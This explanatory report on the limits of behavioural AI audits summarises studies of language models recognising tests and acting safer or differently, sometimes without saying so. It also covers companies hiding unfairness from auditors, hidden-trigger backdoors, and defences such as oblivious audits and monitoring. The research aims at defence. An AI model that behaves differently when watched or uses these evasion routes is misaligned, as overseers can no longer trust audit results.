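In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a direct effect. They identified 5,000 neurons that were unusually active or inactive when a model wrote about being tested. When they held these neurons at their usual values, the share of answers that mentioned a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8%, depending on the model and benchmark, to 1.4% or less.

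In one of the models, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even among answers that had never mentioned a test. The loss of these mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. About half of the drop occurred because the same neurons also directly affect refusal. Experiments that alter a model's internals can therefore exaggerate how much recognising a test matters.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, also from ICML 2026, found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a possible test of its limits. An audit can therefore overstate harmful compliance as well as understate it, and *b* − *g* can have either sign.

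Models can also change their behaviour during tests without mentioning that they are being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that they had trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning, a difference of 7.0% remained in one model and 65.3% in another. Because these models were trained to behave differently, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary models do so.

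Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer on safety tests, without ever mentioning a test. Such documents are easy to find online, so a model could pick up the same knowledge from its normal training data.

It is well established that AI systems can recognise tests, but the effect of this recognition on their behaviour ranges from negligible to large, depending on the model and the test. An auditor who reports a low failure rate on recognisable tests therefore cannot assume that recognition had no effect on the model she audited.

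### Perturbations that resemble real data

One defence is to make probes harder to distinguish from real inputs. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that a biased classifier can appear harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations because the perturbations these methods use are off-distribution. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020), Saito, Capel and colleagues responded by replacing LIME's usual perturbations with more realistic ones. They trained a generator on real records and used it to produce cases that shared the original person's categories, such as sex or type of job. A second network, trained to tell real records from generated ones, then discarded the least convincing cases.

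They tested this on three datasets with classifiers that depended entirely on one sensitive feature but were designed to hide this. The table shows how often LIME ranked that feature first.

| Dataset | Ordinary LIME | Realistic perturbations | Realistic perturbations, if the adversary has the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0% | 99.9% | 84.3% |
| German credit | 0% | 60.8% | 28.8% |
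| Communities and crime | 0% | 7.0% | 6.2% |

The last dataset has 100 features, compared with nine in each of the others, so requiring the sensitive feature to rank first is a demanding test. An auditor who looked at the top ten features would have found the sensitive one in 84% of explanations, compared with 9% using ordinary LIME.

The defence requires enough real records to train a generator, which many outside auditors lack. It also works better if the auditor keeps the generator secret, as the last column shows. On a standard measure of how well explanations predict the system's answers to similar cases, its explanations scored slightly higher than ordinary LIME's on two datasets and slightly lower on the third.

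### Checking answers against private data

An auditor can also look for signs that a company has altered its answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor has a private set of cases with known correct answers. She first checks whether the company's answers treat two groups equally, then whether they are about as accurate as a competent model's would be. If the correct answers differ between the groups, a company that changes its answers to equalise them will usually make more errors, so too many errors are a reason for suspicion.

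Suppose an auditor has 1,000 cases, half from each group, and knows that competent models get 8% to 12% of them wrong. She has to accept any error rate up to 12%, or she might accuse an honest company. A company whose model gets 8% wrong could therefore add 40 errors without failing the audit. If all of them fall in one group, they change that group's approval rate by 8 percentage points. On an easier task, where competent models get 2% to 3% wrong, the company could add only 10 errors, or 2 points.

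The check works only if the auditor's data is private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows what the auditor will accept can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. The check also fails if the correct answers are perfectly balanced between the groups, because a company can then equalise its answers without losing accuracy.

In their experiments, simulated companies could often hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the number of labelled cases from 100 to 5,000 prevented all deception in one of four settings, where models judged whether people in photographs were smiling. This task is easy for models and their accuracy on it varies little, so the auditor could set a strict limit. In the other setting with photographs and the two with employment data, some unfairness stayed hidden even with 5,000 cases.

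These results describe a difficult case for the auditor, because the company receives all her queries at once and recognises every one. They also depend on the assumption that an honest company always passes her accuracy check, but an honest model could fail it if her labels come from a different population than the company's customers.

### Oblivious audits

Godinot and colleagues propose to let the company know that an audit is taking place, but not which answers the auditor will read. Their protocol has three steps:

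1. The auditor and the company agree on a large set of candidate inputs.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and commits to the answers, so that it cannot change them later.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random selection through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries she reads. She calculates the fairness metric from these answers.

The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the company does not reveal more about its model. The method is also fast. A retrieval from an 8-gigabyte database takes under four seconds and uses about 2.4 megabytes of data.

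Without such protection, a small number of false answers can change the result. In an audit of 400 people, 200 from each group, two changed answers are enough to hide a difference of one percentage point. To catch false answers, the auditor includes some "canaries", inputs whose true answers she already knows, for example because she has queried the public version of the system. If the company has changed *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one change is

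$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{qm}{n}\right)^k$$

If a company changes two of 400 answers and cannot recognise the five canaries among them, the chance of detection is only 2.5%. Under the oblivious protocol, *n* becomes the size of the candidate set and *m* becomes the number of changes across the whole set. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detection for companies that want to hide half of their unfairness from an auditor with 50 canaries.

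| Data and groups compared | Ordinary audit | Oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| COMPAS, gender | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Credit card clients, gender | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay (hate speech), language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The oblivious protocol makes detection 1.3 to 1.9 times as likely. The chance of detection remains tiny for HateDay because the original difference was only 0.8 percentage points and the smaller group made up 8% of the data. In the ordinary audit, a company needed to change only 7 of 18,225 answers, though it was also hiding very little.

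The improvement may be smaller in practice. A company cannot predict exactly which answers the auditor will select, so it needs a safety margin. Godinot and colleagues calculate a number of changes that is sufficient for an 80% chance of passing, though fewer may be enough. In their experiments, the calculated margin is so wide that they assume the company removes the whole difference between the groups rather than half of it. For COMPAS and race, a rough calculation with ordinary sampling error suggests that about 94 changes, instead of 156, would give the company an 80% chance of passing. The chance of detection would then be about 75% instead of 90%, compared with 68% for an ordinary audit.

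The protocol also requires the company's cooperation and a candidate set that resembles real use. If the company's system treats all the candidates as tests, the auditor's choice of which ones to read doesn't matter. Then only the canaries can reveal a difference, and only if their known answers come from the system that real users get.

### What behaviour alone can certify

Each of these defences relies on something besides the answers to the auditor's probes, such as real records, private labels or canaries. Srivastava proves that without some such help, even an ideal analysis of the answers can leave a large error. The proof compares two systems that an auditor can hardly tell apart:

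1. One system is safe. The other gives the same answers except on a set of inputs called the trigger, where it causes harm. Harm is measured as a loss between 0 and 1, and *L* is the difference between the average loss on trigger inputs and on all others.
2. Each probe has a probability of at most ε of hitting the trigger. The chance that *m* independent probes all miss is therefore at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If they all miss, both systems give the same answers, and the auditor has no evidence about which one she is testing.
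3. In real use, inputs hit the trigger with a probability of at least δ. The average losses of the two systems therefore differ by at least δ*L*.
4. Whatever loss the auditor reports, it is at least δ*L*/2 away from the true value for one of the systems.
5. Suppose a coin toss decides which system she gets. When every probe misses, her report is on the wrong side at least half the time. Her expected error is therefore at least

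$$\frac{1}{2} \times (1-\varepsilon)^m \times \frac{\delta L}{2} = \frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

An average over the two systems cannot exceed the larger of the two errors, so this minimum applies to at least one of them. If *m*ε is at most 1/6, the chance that all the probes miss is at least 5/6, and the minimum becomes

$$\frac{5}{24}\,\delta L$$

Suppose the trigger makes up 1 in 100,000 probes but 10% of real inputs, and the unsafe system fails every time on the trigger and never on anything else, so that *L* is 1. An auditor who sends 10,000 probes has an expected error of at least 2.1 percentage points for one of the two systems, or 2.3 by the more exact formula. With 300,000 probes, the minimum falls to 0.12 points, because at least one probe will almost certainly hit the trigger. If no probe can hit it, the minimum stays at 2.5 points however many she sends.

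When the two systems give identical answers to every probe, the auditor has to report the same figure for both. Since the true rates are 0 and 10%, her figure is wrong by at least 5 percentage points for at least one of them.

Adaptive audits still face this difficulty in the worst case. Srivastava shows that a trigger can be scattered so evenly over the input space that every query, however it is chosen, has the same small chance of hitting it. The guaranteed error is much smaller here, though, because it depends on ε rather than δ. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some systems also have a trigger that is present in every real input but that no auditor could find with a feasible amount of computation if she lacks certain information available in the real users' environment.

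Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, makes a similar argument for AI agents, whose behaviour can depend on everything that has happened so far. An agent that works for months can reach situations that a two-hour test never produces. Two agents could then behave identically in every situation the test can reach, while one of them fails in a situation the test can't reach. If each test run reaches the dangerous situation with probability ε, the auditor needs on the order of 1/ε runs to detect the failure reliably, and no number of runs is enough if ε is zero.

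Liu uses "bridge assumption" for an assumption that connects the situations in a test to those in deployment. The auditor can expand the test to cover more situations, limit the kinds of system she considers possible, or use trusted evidence other than behaviour. For instance, if she knows that a loan model approves everyone above a single income cut-off, her probes can reveal how it treats applicants she has never tested. Liu considers behavioural tests without such an assumption useful for finding faults and estimating risk within the tested distribution, but not for certifying that a deployed system is safe.

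### How far the limits reach

These theorems concern the worst systems that fit the auditor's evidence. Srivastava acknowledges that they do not show that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The evidence from language models is consistent with test recognition having either a small or a large effect. An auditor with good reason to think that a model behaves much the same in tests and in real use can therefore expect a much smaller error, but that reason is a bridge assumption, which a clean test result cannot support.

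Better-matched probes weaken the argument by bringing ε closer to δ. The total variation bound limits the remaining error, but it is little use for free text. It is encouraging that GPT-5.2 has trouble telling replayed conversations from real ones, but a detector can miss a rare difference that affects the model's behaviour.

Monitoring after release removes the mismatch because the auditor observes real use. In the example where 10% of real inputs hit the trigger, a random sample of 30 conversations has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. An auditor using test prompts needs about 300,000 for the same chance. By then, however, users have already met the failure, and someone still has to recognise it. Continuous monitoring can also catch a company that changes its model after an audit, a possibility that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues regard as an inherent weakness of one-time audits.

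Access to a model's internals changes the premises in another way. Suppose a detector inside the model recognises the trigger state 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of other inputs. If it flags 9.25% of real inputs, the auditor can estimate how often the trigger occurs:

$$\frac{0.0925 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.05$$

An auditor who uses a detector of test recognition needs real inputs and accurate figures for the detector's errors. Feng and colleagues found that the same neurons affect both test recognition and refusal, so it can be hard to know what such a detector measures. Researchers can check a detector on models they have trained to behave differently in tests, but its error rates may differ for a model that acquired the behaviour by accident.

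IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, standardise meaningful access for independent evaluators and strengthen safeguards after release. Readable reasoning is the least reliable of these, since a model can change its behaviour in response to a test without mentioning it. The other two give auditors evidence that does not depend on whether the model recognises their probes.
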